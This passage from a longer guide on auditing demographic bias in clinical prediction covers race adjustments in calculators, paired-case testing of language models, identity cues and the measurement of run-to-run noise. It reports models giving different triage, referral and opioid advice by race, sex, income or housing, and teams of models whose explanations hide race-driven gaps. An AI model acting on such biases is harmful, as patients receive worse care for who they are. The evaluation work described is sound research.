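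For the patient in group A, the odds rise from 0.02/0.98 to 0.102, a risk of 9%. For the patient in group B, they rise from 0.08/0.92 to 0.435, a risk of 30%. If doctors order a further test when the risk is above 15%, only the patient in group B should have it. This difference in treatment is justified if the figures are right and the record contains nothing else relevant.

Ignoring the group can also cause harm. If the groups are the same size, the average risk is 5% before the symptom and 21% after it, so both patients would have the test. The threshold is supposed to be the risk at which a test's expected benefits equal its expected harms, so the patient in group A, whose risk is 9%, would on average be worse off for having it. The group matters less when the evidence is stronger. With a likelihood ratio of 50, the risks would be 51% and 81%, and both patients would need the test.

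Now suppose doctors have been missing half the cases in group A, so the true rate there is 4% rather than the recorded 2%. The risk after the symptom is then 17%, which is above the threshold, so the patient in group A should have the test after all. This label bias made an unjustified difference between the groups look justified. The evaluator should therefore find out where the 2% came from.

A more direct variable can make the group irrelevant to predicting disease. Suppose the disease depends on a blood marker that 10% of group A and 70% of group B carry. In both groups, 11% of people with the marker and 1% without it have the disease. This produces the original rates of 2% in group A and 8% in group B.

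| | Risk before the symptom | Risk after the symptom | Further test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, marker unknown | 2% | 9% | No |
| Group B, marker unknown | 8% | 30% | Yes |
| Marker present, either group | 11% | 38% | Yes |
| Marker absent, either group | 1% | 5% | No |

Once the model has a patient's marker result, its advice should not depend on the patient's group. If it still did, the model would miss group A patients with a 38% risk and send group B patients with a 5% risk for a test they don't need.

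Who gains or loses depends partly on whether the test is scarce. Different suggestions for each group can suit both when there are enough tests for everyone, but otherwise the groups compete for them. Paulus and Kent argue that using race to decide who gets a donor organ raises different ethical issues from using it to help someone decide whether to take a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol.

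A model can also get the direction of a difference right but its size wrong. For example, OLMo-7B exaggerated the real majority of women among people with multiple sclerosis. An evaluator should therefore record which group should have the higher rate and roughly how large a difference the evidence supports.

### The dispute over race in clinical prediction

Race is the hardest case for these questions because it can stand in for ancestry, income, pollution or the way doctors have treated someone. Many medical calculators have adjusted for it. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones (2020) warned that such adjustments may direct more attention or resources to white patients than to members of minorities. They asked clinicians to consider whether an adjustment is likely to relieve inequities or make them worse and, if it would make them worse, to examine whether it is warranted.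 They didn't say that every adjustment is wrong. Critics interviewed by The EDU Ledger raise a broader objection, that doctors who use race encourage people to think of it as something real.

*Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions* (Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani 2022; journal version 2023) defends the use of race until something better is available. Its main argument is that a clinician can always ignore an extra piece of information, so having it can't make the best available decision worse. If race helps to predict illness, however crudely, leaving it out will generally worsen expected health for patients of all races. The argument assumes that the predictions are accurate and that the clinician's only goal is the patient's health. Manski and colleagues think many opponents of using race have another goal, eliminating disparities between groups, and should say so.

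How much including race in predictions improves health is a separate question. *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2025) compared risk predictions with and without race for heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer. Predictions without race were often badly off for particular groups. For example, they underestimated Black patients' risk of heart disease. Yet at least 95% of people got the same recommendation either way, and most of the others were so close to the decision threshold that the change made little difference to them. The paper counted the benefit of treating one person who has the disease as one unit, before costs. For heart disease, predictions without race provided 388 units per 10,000 people, and including race added 2.

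Using race made more difference when treatment was scarce. If only people with a heart disease risk above 12% could have statins, using race would add about 80 units per 10,000 Black patients. Race is therefore most useful in the decisions where Paulus and Kent find its use most troubling. Coots and colleagues assumed that the predictions with race were accurate, so their study can't show that they are.

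Unequal care can itself be a reason to use race. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied the risk of colorectal cancer in 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States. Black participants had slightly more of this cancer than white participants but reported a family history of it less often (5.9% against 8.4%), probably because information about their families was less complete. A reported family history raised the odds of cancer by about 74% for white participants and not at all for Black participants. A calculator that left out race gave "no family history" the same weight for everyone, so it underestimated Black participants' risk. When race was added, Black participants made up 74.4% of the half rated at highest risk, up from 66.1%.

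Here the fault was in one of the inputs, and the outcome was fairly reliable because it came partly from cancer registries and death records. Zink and colleagues warn that adjusting for race may not help when the outcome itself is biased. Hospital admission is a riskier outcome to predict because it depends on a clinician's decision. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* (2026) found that including race could lead to underestimates for some groups, and suggests using race to check such models rather than to make predictions.

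UTICalc, a calculator for urinary infections in young children, shows what can happen when developers replace race with more direct variables. It recommends taking urine through a catheter, which is uncomfortable, if the risk of infection is 2% or more. The 2018 version used race, which the 2022 version replaced with how long the child had had a fever and whether the child had had a urinary infection before. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) compares the two versions. Among 112 Black children, the new version added a catheter recommendation for 27 and removed it for 7. Among 180 other children, it added the recommendation for 8 and removed it for 35. The new version also came closer to finding the same share of infections in both groups. The estimated value of the outcomes barely changed, but the researchers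 based this value on costs in dollars, which may not capture what a missed infection or a needless catheter means to a family.

Manski and colleagues are right that an accurate calculator that includes race can't do worse for patients than one without it, but the gain is often small and depends on the outcome having been recorded fairly. Replacing race with a better variable is preferable where one exists. A committee can read a calculator's adjustment for race and vote to remove it, but a language model's adjustment isn't written out as a number, so evaluators have to infer it from the model's answers.

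### Kidney function

Doctors usually use the level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. According to *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (2025), older equations raised the estimate for Black patients by about 16%, on the conjecture that their creatinine was higher because they had more muscle. In the United States, patients can start building up waiting time for a transplant when their estimate falls to 20. A Black patient whose unadjusted estimate was 18 got an adjusted estimate of 18 × 1.159 = 20.9, so their waiting time could not start until their kidneys got worse.

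A national task force recommended a kidney function equation without race in 2021, and transplant centres have had to use one since July 2022. The transplant network also credited waiting time to Black patients whom the old equation had delayed. Epocrates' *Race-neutral kidney function policy boosts transplant access for Black patients* (2026) reports that more than 21,000 candidates gained a median of 1.7 years. The change was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings of Black candidates, at least in the short term.

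The same patients may be worse off in other ways, because a lower estimate can mean a smaller dose of a drug. *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer* (2025) describes a simulation with 340 Black cancer patients. When race was dropped from the old equation, the number who would be refused a drug or given an adjusted dose rose by 61% to 163%, depending on the drug. But that simulation only deleted the adjustment, whereas the 2021 equation was refitted to the data. *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient from Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation Equations* (2025) found that the 2021 equation had little effect on dosing and eligibility for diabetes drugs.

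A more direct variable could help with both problems. Cystatin C is a blood protein that also indicates kidney function. Manski and colleagues cite an analysis in which many equations without race misclassified more patients than equations with race, but one based on cystatin C did not. A language model was probably trained on many years of text that uses the old adjustment. If it still gives a higher estimate of kidney function because a patient is Black, an evaluator should count the difference as unjustified.

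### Reactions to drugs

Some drug reactions vary with ancestry because the gene variants that contribute to them do. Carbamazepine, an epilepsy drug, can cause a life-threatening skin reaction in people with the gene variant HLA-B\*15:02, which is much more common in parts of Asia than in Europe. A model may therefore be right to suggest a genetic test more readily for a patient of Thai descent than for one of European descent. Once the result is known, the decision to prescribe the drug should depend on that result, and ancestry adds little.

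The size of the difference also matters. *Unequal Treatment* mentions enalapril, a drug for preventing heart failure, to which racial groups respond differently on average. It attributes such differences to genetic variants more common in some populations than others, and calls the differences small compared with the benefits most treatments bring to everyone. A model that withheld a useful drug from a whole group because of a modest average difference would exaggerate a real effect.

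### Symptoms that differ by sex

Sex can change how strongly a symptom indicates a disease, as well as how common the disease is. Suppose that 80% of men and 60% of women with a heart attack have chest pressure, and that 30% of patients of either sex without a heart attack have it. The absence of chest pressure has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.7 = 0.29 for men and 0.4/0.7 = 0.57 for women. If a man and a woman each start with a 10% risk of heart attack, the absence of chest pressure lowers his risk to 3% and hers to 6%.

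Men in their forties do have more heart attacks than women of the same age, which is a reason to rate John's risk higher than Jane's. But neither of them had chest pain, and its absence should have reassured a doctor less about Jane. If the woman's starting risk were 5%, it would end up at about 3%, the same as the man's. These figures are invented, but they show why a higher base rate in men isn't enough to justify Docus AI's higher rating for John. To justify the ratings, the company would need real figures for both effects.

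### Pain treatment

A patient's race is almost no help in judging how much pain relief they need once a doctor knows how much pain they are in, what caused it and what they have already taken. Past prescriptions are a poor guide to that need because doctors have undertreated Black patients' pain. Records of the drugs patients obtained also partly reflect what local pharmacies stocked. A study cited in *Unequal Treatment* found adequate opioid supplies in only a quarter of pharmacies in mostly non-white neighbourhoods, compared with 72% in mostly white ones.

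A lower starting dose of opioids can be justified for an 85-year-old, because older patients are often more sensitive to these drugs and clear them more slowly. Even then, kidney function, weight and the patient's other medicines are better guides than age alone. None of these reasons applies if a model suggests a lower dose for a Black patient than for a white patient with the same pain and the same record.

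## Testing a model with cases that differ only in the patient's identity

A hospital can look for a difference like this with a paired-case test, which gives the model the same case twice and changes only the patient's identity. If the model suggests a lower dose when the patient is described as a Black man than when he is described as a white man, the illness can't explain the difference. Comparing the model's suggestions for the hospital's real Black and white patients would be weaker evidence, because the two groups may also differ in age, illness and earlier treatment.

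The method comes from research on discrimination by people. In an experiment reported in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with similar CVs under names such as Emily and Lakisha, and compared how often employers replied. A language model is easier to test than an employer, because an evaluator can submit thousands of pairs and keep the first version of a case from affecting the answer to the second. The result still depends on which cases the evaluator chooses, how the text reveals the patient's identity and which part of the answer the evaluator compares.

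### Choosing the cases

In most of the cases, the patient's identity should make no difference to the right answer. The evaluator has to establish this before the test, using criteria such as those in the previous section. *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used 50 cases that clinicians wrote for the study. The cases covered 44 specialties, and in each case guidelines supported the same first diagnostic steps for men and women. New cases are useful because no model can have been trained on them.

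Real records are closer to what the model will process in practice, so a hospital should include some of its own. Aljohani and colleagues used 352 real visits to a children's emergency department, but they kept only visits with fairly complete notes. A hospital should also include short or vague notes, because a model given little clinical information can rely more on assumptions about the patient. *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness* (Tessler, Omar and colleagues, 2026) examined the effects of both clinical detail and the patient's description.

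Borderline cases are the most sensitive to a change in the patient's identity. A patient whose heart has stopped gets the highest urgency rating whoever they are, but a small influence can change the rating of a patient who is between levels 2 and 3. A set of only borderline cases would exaggerate how often the model's answers change in practice, so the evaluator should also include ordinary cases.

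A model that ignored every mention of identity would score perfectly on these cases. The test therefore also needs control cases in which identity should change the answer. For example, a 25-year-old woman with lower abdominal pain needs a pregnancy test, but a man of the same age doesn't. A model that treats the two alike has failed, even though it would score well on a count of changed answers.

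Aljohani and colleagues added a different control by inserting clinical facts that should raise a child's urgency. When they added that the child was having a seizure on arrival, their fine-tuned model raised the urgency in every case. The same model rarely reacted to race or insurance, and the seizure result rules out the explanation that it ignored whatever came at the end of the prompt.

### Keeping everything else the same

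The instructions, the settings and the order of the facts must be identical in both versions. Tsintsiper and colleagues left placeholders for the patient's sex and pronouns and had a program fill them in. In *MEDEQUALQA*, Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2025) instead had a language model swap "he" and "she". This is quicker for existing text, but the model may also change other words.

Many studies compare each version with a neutral one that leaves identity out. This can mislead, because adding any words at all may change the answer. Aljohani and colleagues appended one line of "additional patient context" to each case and compared the result with the case alone. These are their results for Qwen2.5-7B before fine-tuning:

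| Added line | Less urgent | More urgent | Any change |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 8.8% | 7.1% | 15.9% |
| Non-Hispanic Black | 10.5% | 8.5% | 19.0% |
| Speaks English | 14.2% | 4.8% | 19.0% |
| Needs an interpreter | 8.8% | 17.1% | 25.9% |

The label "Black" changed the model's answer in a fifth of cases, but the label "White" had nearly the same effect, so the second row alone doesn't show that the model is biased about Black children. Subtracting the "more urgent" column from the "less urgent" one gives a net shift towards less urgency of 1.7 percentage points for white children and 2.0 for Black children, which is almost no difference. The difference was much larger for language, where the line about English lowered urgency by a net 9.4 points and the line about an interpreter raised it by 8.3. An evaluator should therefore compare the labels with each other and use the neutral version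 only to see which of them changed the answer.

Changing one characteristic at a time takes fewer runs and is easy to interpret, but it can miss an effect that appears only when characteristics are combined, such as one specific to uninsured women. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, tested every combination of two values each for sex, ethnicity, education, income and insurance, which gave 2⁵ = 32 versions of each case. With 19 cases, three Chinese models and 25 runs of each version, they needed 45,600 answers.

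### Choosing the identity cue

An identity cue is whatever in the text tells the model who the patient is. Each of the usual ones has a cost:

| Cue | Example | For it | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated label | "Black woman" | Changes very little text, and most models recognise it | May prompt unusually careful answers |
| Name | "Tyrone" | Common in real use | Also suggests social class, and models often don't infer the group |
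| Dialect | "I done had" instead of "I have had" | Some patients write this way | Rewrites the description of the symptoms |
| Earlier conversation | A user's previous chats | Close to how people use chatbots | Adds length and unrelated topics |
| Social circumstances | "Uninsured", "homeless" | Common in hospital notes | May carry clinical information |

Dialect became a standard cue after Hofmann and colleagues reported in 2024 that it affected models' decisions about people's character, employability and criminality. They studied speakers in general, not patients, but showed that a test using only stated labels could miss a bias. Of the cues, hospital staff are most likely to write down social circumstances. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) used 32 indirect cues, each with a favourable and an unfavourable wording. Because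 both wordings add a phrase, pairing them avoids the problem with neutral versions.

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested whether these cues are interchangeable, using 14.8 million prompts that asked for advice on health, pay or the law. A typical health prompt mentioned unexplained weight loss and asked whether to see a doctor. The researchers used a label, a name or an earlier conversation to signal that the user was Black or white, male or female, and also used dialect to signal race. They compared the answers of GPT-5.2 and two smaller open models.

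The choice of cue affected the models' responses more than the choice of group. A model's responses to Black and white users had a correlation of about 0.98 across prompts when the cue was the same, but its responses to users of the same group had a correlation of only about 0.66 when the cues differed. In eight of the nine combinations of model and subject, at least two cues gave statistically clear racial differences in opposite directions. These eight included all three combinations about pay and at least two of the three about health. A test with a single cue got the direction of the racial difference wrong 32% of the time, taking the majority of cues as the reference.

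With samples this large, even tiny differences are statistically clear, and names and earlier conversations mostly produced differences close to zero. Dialect had its largest effects in the open model OLMo 2, where it changed average outcomes by 4% to 8%. The study shows that an evaluator who has tested only names knows little about how the model responds to labels or dialect, though it doesn't show that models treat Black users very differently.

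One reason for the conflict is that models often fail to infer identity from the cue. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to guess the user's race, it identified 99% of Black users from a stated label, between 9% and 36% from names, about 10% from dialect and under 2% from earlier conversations. A test that uses names may therefore find no difference only because the model didn't identify the patient as Black. The other reason is that cues can affect answers in ways unrelated to inferred identity. OLMo 2 never inferred that a user writing in African American English was Black, but its answers still changed, presumably because of the wording itself.

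Worse advice harms a patient whether the model is responding to their recorded race or their dialect, but the remedies differ. Deleting race from the record won't help a patient who gets worse advice because of their dialect. Evaluators should test the cues that will appear when the model is in use, which are labels and social circumstances for a summary of hospital notes, and the patient's own language for a chatbot. They should keep the results for each cue separate, because opposite effects could cancel out in an average.

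### Choosing what to score

A triage level is the easiest answer to score. Every emergency patient gets one, and the levels are in order, so the evaluator can see both the direction and the size of a change. If group A gets the more urgent level in $a$ of $n$ pairs and group B in $b$ of them, two figures summarise the result:

$$\text{change rate} = \frac{a + b}{n} \qquad \text{net difference} = \frac{a - b}{n}$$

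If the model's answer changes in 20 of 200 pairs, the change rate is 10% whether those changes split 15 to 5 or 10 to 10, but the net difference is 5% with the first split and zero with the second. Only the first suggests that one group is at a disadvantage, though the second is still a reason to doubt the model's reliability. Liu and colleagues found a pattern more like the second. Changing a patient's characteristics significantly altered how highly the models ranked the experts' preferred diagnosis in 11 of the 19 cases. Apart from an advantage for insured patients, no group consistently did better.

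Tests and treatments affect the patient more directly, but more of them isn't always better, because an unnecessary scan or hospital admission can do harm. The evaluator therefore has to decide for each case whether more or less care would disadvantage the patient. Liu and colleagues also had the models rate statements about whether a patient was honest or needed pain relief. Such ratings may reveal an attitude that hasn't yet affected a decision, which also makes them weaker evidence of harm.

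The model's written reasoning is the hardest part to score and often the part a doctor reads most closely. *Beyond Accuracy* (Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) searched the explanations of six models for stereotypes using GPT-4o mini, which was also one of the six. GPT-4o mini marked 3,128 pieces of evidence but put 1,932 in a category called "Other", and no clinician checked any of the 3,128. A program can narrow down which explanations to read, but clinicians should judge a sample without knowing which version of the patient each explanation came from.

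### Emergency patients with 32 identities

Two earlier studies led researchers to take the problem seriously. In 2023, Omiye and colleagues tested four commercial models, and all four repeated debunked medical claims about race at some point (described in *Same child, different risk*). In 2024, Zack and colleagues found that GPT-4 recommended advanced imaging less often for patients from under-represented racial groups. Both studies used models that are now several generations old.

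In April 2025, Mahmud Omar and colleagues at the Mount Sinai health system in New York published a much larger paired-case test in *Nature Medicine*. The test collected 1.7 million answers from nine models, using 1,000 emergency cases with 32 versions of each, according to *Mount Sinai flags AI bias in clinical decision-making* in Becker's Hospital Review. The versions differed in details such as race, income, housing and gender identity. Half of the cases were real and half synthetic, according to AIM Research's *Not All Patients Are Equal in the Eyes of AI*.

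The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or a mental health assessment when the patient was Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended more CT and MRI scans for high-income patients, and more often recommended basic tests or none for low-income patients. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, the models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often as clinically indicated.

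The researchers compared each model's answers with doctors' judgements and with its answer to a version without any identity. They concluded that neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported differences of this size. This argument is strong for income, because a high income is not a medical reason for a scan. It is less conclusive for housing and mental health. Mental illness is more common among homeless people, which could justify offering them assessments somewhat more readily, so the dispute is about how much more readily. The figure of six to seven times also uses the doctors' judgement as its baseline, so it includes any general tendency of the models to recommend too many assessments as well as the effect of the label.

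*Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), a smaller preliminary version of the study, tested nine models on 500 synthetic cases with 23 identities, asking four questions about each patient. All nine models showed significant differences by identity on whether to assess mental health, seven on where to treat the patient, four on further tests and two on urgency. With the models combined, Black, Native American, homeless and transgender patients were more likely to be rated urgent, but only by 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points. Because the effect on triage was small in this version, most of the concern should be about mental health assessments.

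*Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* (Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in ten models, using 100 synthetic cases of stomach and bowel complaints and 33 patient identities. The models were more likely to recommend a mental health referral for patients who were homeless, poor or unemployed and for some transgender patients. The odds of referral for Black homeless patients were 1.63 times those for the neutral version, so a model that referred 20% of neutral patients would refer 29% of Black homeless patients. The two studies share several researchers and much of their method, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

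The multiple-choice questions in these tests also end after one answer, whereas a doctor can ask follow-up questions. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, the researchers plan to simulate longer clinical conversations and try models in hospitals.

### Sex assumptions in neutral cases

Tsintsiper and colleagues first left out the patient's sex and asked four models to guess it from cases in which it should have been impossible to tell. At a temperature of 0.5, GPT-4o mini guessed "female" 70% of the time, DeepSeek 61%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 59% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 36%. All four always guessed that the psychiatric patients were women and the cardiac patients were men.

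The researchers argue that real differences in disease rates can't explain such uniform guesses, since depression and anxiety are at most about twice as common in women. The arithmetic partly supports them, because a model that had correctly learned a two-to-one ratio would answer "female" 80% of the time at this temperature, not 100%. But the 50 cases are spread over 44 specialties, so most specialties have only one or two cases, and each case is repeated ten times. The result for psychiatry may therefore reflect the details of a single case.

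Doctors also wouldn't ask a model for a forced guess. When the researchers allowed the models to decline, GPT-4o mini always did, and the others declined between 58% and 84% of the time. To test whether sex influenced the models' medical advice, the researchers also stated the patient's sex and asked for the five most likely diagnoses. At the same temperature, the lists for male and female patients contained different diagnoses in 58% of cases for DeepSeek and Gemini, 66% for Claude and 78% for GPT-4o mini.

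The researchers report no comparison between two sets of answers for the same sex, so there is no baseline for judging those percentages. GPT-4o mini's male and female lists had much less in common at higher temperatures, which suggests that randomness accounts for a good part of the difference. The test shows that models associate certain diseases with certain groups of patients, but it is weaker evidence that these associations change the diagnosis.

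### Paediatric triage by open models

Aljohani and colleagues compared ten open models, which a hospital can run on its own computers. They dropped one from the bias tests because it rarely gave the same answer twice. The prompt told the models to ignore race, language, insurance and housing, so any effect of these factors occurred despite that instruction.

Larger models weren't consistently more stable. Adding a line about race or language changed the urgency level in 19% of cases for Qwen2.5-7B and 53% for GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model. Training on medical text didn't guarantee stability either, since one version of Google's MedGemma changed its answer in 72% of cases. After the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on triage cases, its rate fell to under 5%.

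The fine-tuned model still had weaknesses. It lowered the urgency in 10.5% of cases when the added line said the child arrived during a busy night or weekend shift, which doesn't change how ill the child is. And if the nurses whose levels it learned from underrated the urgency of a type of illness, the model could give both versions of a patient the same wrong level and still pass the paired-case test. Detecting that error requires comparing the model's levels with what later happened to patients.

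### Teams of models

Some developers now have several copies of a model discuss a case before answering, hoping the copies will correct each other. Averaging their answers would reduce random errors but not a bias that all the copies share. Discussion is more complicated than averaging, so an experiment is needed to find out whether it reduces shared bias.

In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) ran this kind of test with 120 cases based on real emergency visits. For each of five models, they built teams of five copies, linked in four different ways. In one arrangement every copy read all the others' answers, and in another each read only the previous copy's answer. The copies first answered alone, then revised their answers over two rounds, and a final step combined the answers.

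In all 20 combinations of model and arrangement, the teams rated Black patients as slightly more urgent than otherwise identical white patients. The average gap ranged from 0.02 to 0.07 of a triage level, and the largest was equivalent to moving seven patients in every hundred by one level. Black patients would therefore be seen sooner than white patients with the same symptoms. The researchers repeated every combination three times and never found a gap in the opposite direction.

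Discussion widened the gap for some models and narrowed it for others. Telling the final step to be fair, or removing every mention of race from what it read, changed the gap by no more than about 0.02. By then the copies had already assigned slightly different urgency levels based on the patient's race, and nothing indicated to the final step that those levels were wrong. In 62 of 720 paired runs with written reasons, the two versions of the case got different levels. None of the 1,983 explanations in those runs mentioned race, so a doctor reading only one patient's file would find nothing wrong with it.

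Wang and colleagues base their conclusion on the consistent direction of the gaps, because the individual gaps are too small and the samples too limited to compare one arrangement with another. That consistency is weaker evidence than "20 out of 20" suggests, since every combination used the same 120 patients. The study still gives a hospital good reason to run the paired-case test on the whole system it intends to use, because testing one copy answering alone may give a different result.

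### What the number of positive studies shows

*Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 24 studies published up to July 2024, 22 of which found bias. It warns that researchers publish negative results less often. Suppose there had been 44 studies and half had found bias. If journals published all 22 of those but only two of the others, a review would get the same count.

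The count is also generous, because the review's own table describes four studies as finding no significant bias or very little, including one on GPT-4's diagnoses across racial groups. Many of the 24 also have little to do with treating patients, such as those on recommendation letters, Spanish adjectives and pictures of surgeons. The review shows that researchers who look for bias in language models usually report some, but it can't show how often a given medical model disadvantages a patient, so a hospital still has to test its own model.

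### How a paired-case test can mislead

The most common mistake is to treat a detail as irrelevant when it carries clinical information. Aljohani and colleagues found that adding the line "concerns about safety at home" made the original Qwen model more cautious in 33% of cases. That caution may be right for an injured child, so they left such details, including arrival by ambulance and a recent hospital stay, out of their overall bias figures and reported them separately.

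Medical facts can make the patient's sex informative too. Ghosh and colleagues changed the pronouns in 2,000 medical questions and examined those where GPT-4.1's reasoning changed most. Recurring findings in these questions included a history of breast cancer, which is rare in men, and hirsutism, a diagnosis of excess hair that doctors make in women. A model may be right to reason differently about "him" and "her" in such cases.

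Other pairs fail because no real patient could match the description. Purkayastha and colleagues put a phrase such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with" in front of 150 examination questions, using the age of 45 unless the question opened with a different one. Some questions were about newborns, and at least one was about the statistics of a study and had no patient. Six models changed their answers in 20.3% of comparisons with the original question. The researchers accept that this was a stress test and not a clean measure of the effect of race and sex, since a model may react to the contradiction. Having a clinician read every version before the test would remove most such cases.

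Multiple-choice questions can hide differences in how a model treats patients. A model that leans towards anxiety for a woman and heart disease for a man may still choose the same answer for both if one option is clearly correct. The difference would appear only in a less obvious case or in the explanation. Ghosh and colleagues therefore scored how similar GPT-4.1's explanations were in meaning, with 1 as the highest score. The average across pronouns was about 0.85, but one pair in twenty scored below roughly 0.73. They read samples of pairs from around that level and found that, even when the diagnosis stayed the same, the model sometimes stressed a different symptom, changed the order of the next steps or left out a test.

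A doctor who relied on those explanations might well treat the two patients differently. But the researchers didn't measure how much GPT-4.1's explanations vary when the pronoun stays the same, so some of these changes might have appeared anyway.

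## Telling a group effect from the model's own variability

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a changed answer in a paired-case test isn't by itself evidence of bias. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave a model two identical copies of a case about a patient with two signs of heart damage, and it recommended intensive care for only one. If one copy had described the patient as Black, the difference would have looked like racial bias.

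Most of this variation is deliberate, because a model usually picks each word partly at random, and more so at higher temperature settings. The rest comes from rounding. A commercial service processes many users' requests together, and the mix of requests slightly changes the rounding in the model's calculations, which can change the output when two options are nearly tied.

### Measuring the noise floor

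The noise floor is how often a model changes its answer when given the same prompt again. An evaluator measures it by running each prompt several times and counting how many pairs of runs disagree. Ten runs of one prompt give 45 pairs.

Bellibatlu and colleagues ran 16 invented cases ten times each. In each run, the model made six yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to admit the patient or prescribe an opioid. When two runs of the same case were compared on the same decision, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave different answers in 374 of 4,320 pairs, or 8.7%. This rate, the noise floor, ranged from 2.5% to 23.7% across six models. The two smallest models of known size had the lowest and highest rates, so size did not predict the noise floor.

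The noise floor also depends on the decision. For Haiku, it was 2.2% for intensive care and 17.9% for whether to be cautious about prescribing a controlled drug. The researchers gave the model no criteria for the second decision, so an unclear question may explain some of the disagreement. The model gave the same answer in all ten runs for 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision, so all the noise came from the other 21.

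Setting the temperature to zero eliminated the disagreement in three of the four models run on the researchers' own computer and cut it by 89% in the fourth. The answers of a model accessed through a commercial service still differed in 2.3% of pairs. Taking the majority answer of five runs removed 39% of Haiku's noise. But if the hospital will use the model at its normal temperature and run each prompt once, the evaluator has to test it that way too, because a less noisy setup is in effect a different system.

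### Why the change rate is a weak measure

Suppose a model recommends an opioid for a particular case 90% of the time. Two runs on that case will disagree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%, which is the noise floor. If changing the patient's identity lowers the recommendation rate to 80%, the noise floor for the new version is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%, and the two floors average 25%. The change rate, which is the probability that a run of one version disagrees with a run of the other, is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 26%. A ten-point drop in the recommendation rate therefore puts the change rate one point above the average noise floor.

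Bellibatlu and colleagues give the general rule for yes-or-no decisions:

$$\text{expected change rate} = \frac{f_A + f_B}{2} + \delta^2$$

where $f_A$ and $f_B$ are the noise floors for the two versions of the case and $\delta$ is the difference in the probability of a yes. Both floors matter. If the reference patient had been the one with the 80% chance, the change rate would still be 26%, but the reference floor would be 32%, and an evaluator who measured only that floor would conclude that there was nothing to find.

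In the first part of their November 2026 pain study, Young and Matthews ran four open models on six cases of acute pain. Ministral 3, a 14-billion-parameter model, changed its decision about a strong opioid in 18.8% of pairs of runs that described patients of different race or sex, and in 17.1% of pairs with the same prompt. The 1.7-point gap is small enough to be chance, but it doesn't rule out a real effect. If the model chose the opioid 13 points more often for one group than the other in every case, that would also add only 1.7 points (0.13² = 0.017).

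The direction of the changes is more informative. If identity makes no difference, a changed pair is equally likely to change in either direction. In the earlier example of 200 pairs with 20 changed answers, if each pair comes from a different case, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would occur by chance about 4% of the time. This is McNemar's test, and it needs only one run of each version per case. It can miss effects that run in opposite directions in different cases. For Ministral 3, the largest difference was that Black women got a strong opioid 6.7 percentage points less often than white men, with a 95% confidence interval from 20 points less to 7 points more.

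Random changes largely cancel out in an average, so a strong effect is easy to see. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) reports that influences added to the prompt shifted models' triage choices by 15 percentage points on average, while two sets of runs without them differed by only 1.1 points. Differences between patient groups are usually much smaller than 15 points, so detecting them takes more careful analysis.

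### Several names for each group

A name suggests age, class and region as well as race, and a model may react to any of these. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of models that make decisions about people, warns that Hispanic names may also suggest immigration status. If a test uses only one name per group, evaluators can't tell whether the model is reacting to the group or to that particular name.

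Young and Matthews used two names for each combination of race and sex. One of the models, Gemma 3 12B, rated pain slightly lower for white men than for each of the other seven identities. The difference came from one of the two white men's names, Greg Baker. Patients with that name got an average rating of 7.67 out of 10, while the averages for the other fifteen names ranged from 7.73 to 7.83. The other white man, Todd Walsh, averaged 7.77. The seven other identities averaged 0.13 points more than Greg Baker but only 0.01 more than Todd Walsh.

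If Greg Baker had been the only white man in the test, Gemma would have appeared to take everyone else's pain more seriously. Each name's average comes from 30 answers, so the gap between the two white men amounts to three answers that differ by one point. Young and Matthews didn't test this gap formally, and it may be chance. But if the study had used one name per group, a reader couldn't have known that the result depended on which name was used.

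### Repeated runs

Repeated runs reduce the noise in each case, provided that the evaluator measures the noise floor and the effect of identity in the same way. Many models accept a seed, a number that fixes their random choices. With the same seed, changing the patient's identity altered Ministral 3's opioid decision in only 7.6% of pairs. The 17.1% noise floor comes from runs with different seeds, so comparing the two rates would suggest that changing a patient's race makes the model more consistent. The rates are comparable only if both come from runs with different seeds.

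Using the same seed for both patients can still make an estimate of the average difference between them more precise, but Young and Matthews found no benefit in 11 of the 22 set-ups that accepted a seed. A company can also update a model without notice, so Bellibatlu and colleagues advise mixing the runs for different patients in random order. Otherwise, an update halfway through could look like a difference between groups.

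For yes-or-no questions, an evaluator may not need repeated runs. *Bias patterns in the application of LLMs for clinical decision support* (2024) directly reads the model's probability of refusing pain medication. This method requires access to the probabilities and suits only models that answer without first writing out their reasoning.

### Counting cases instead of answers

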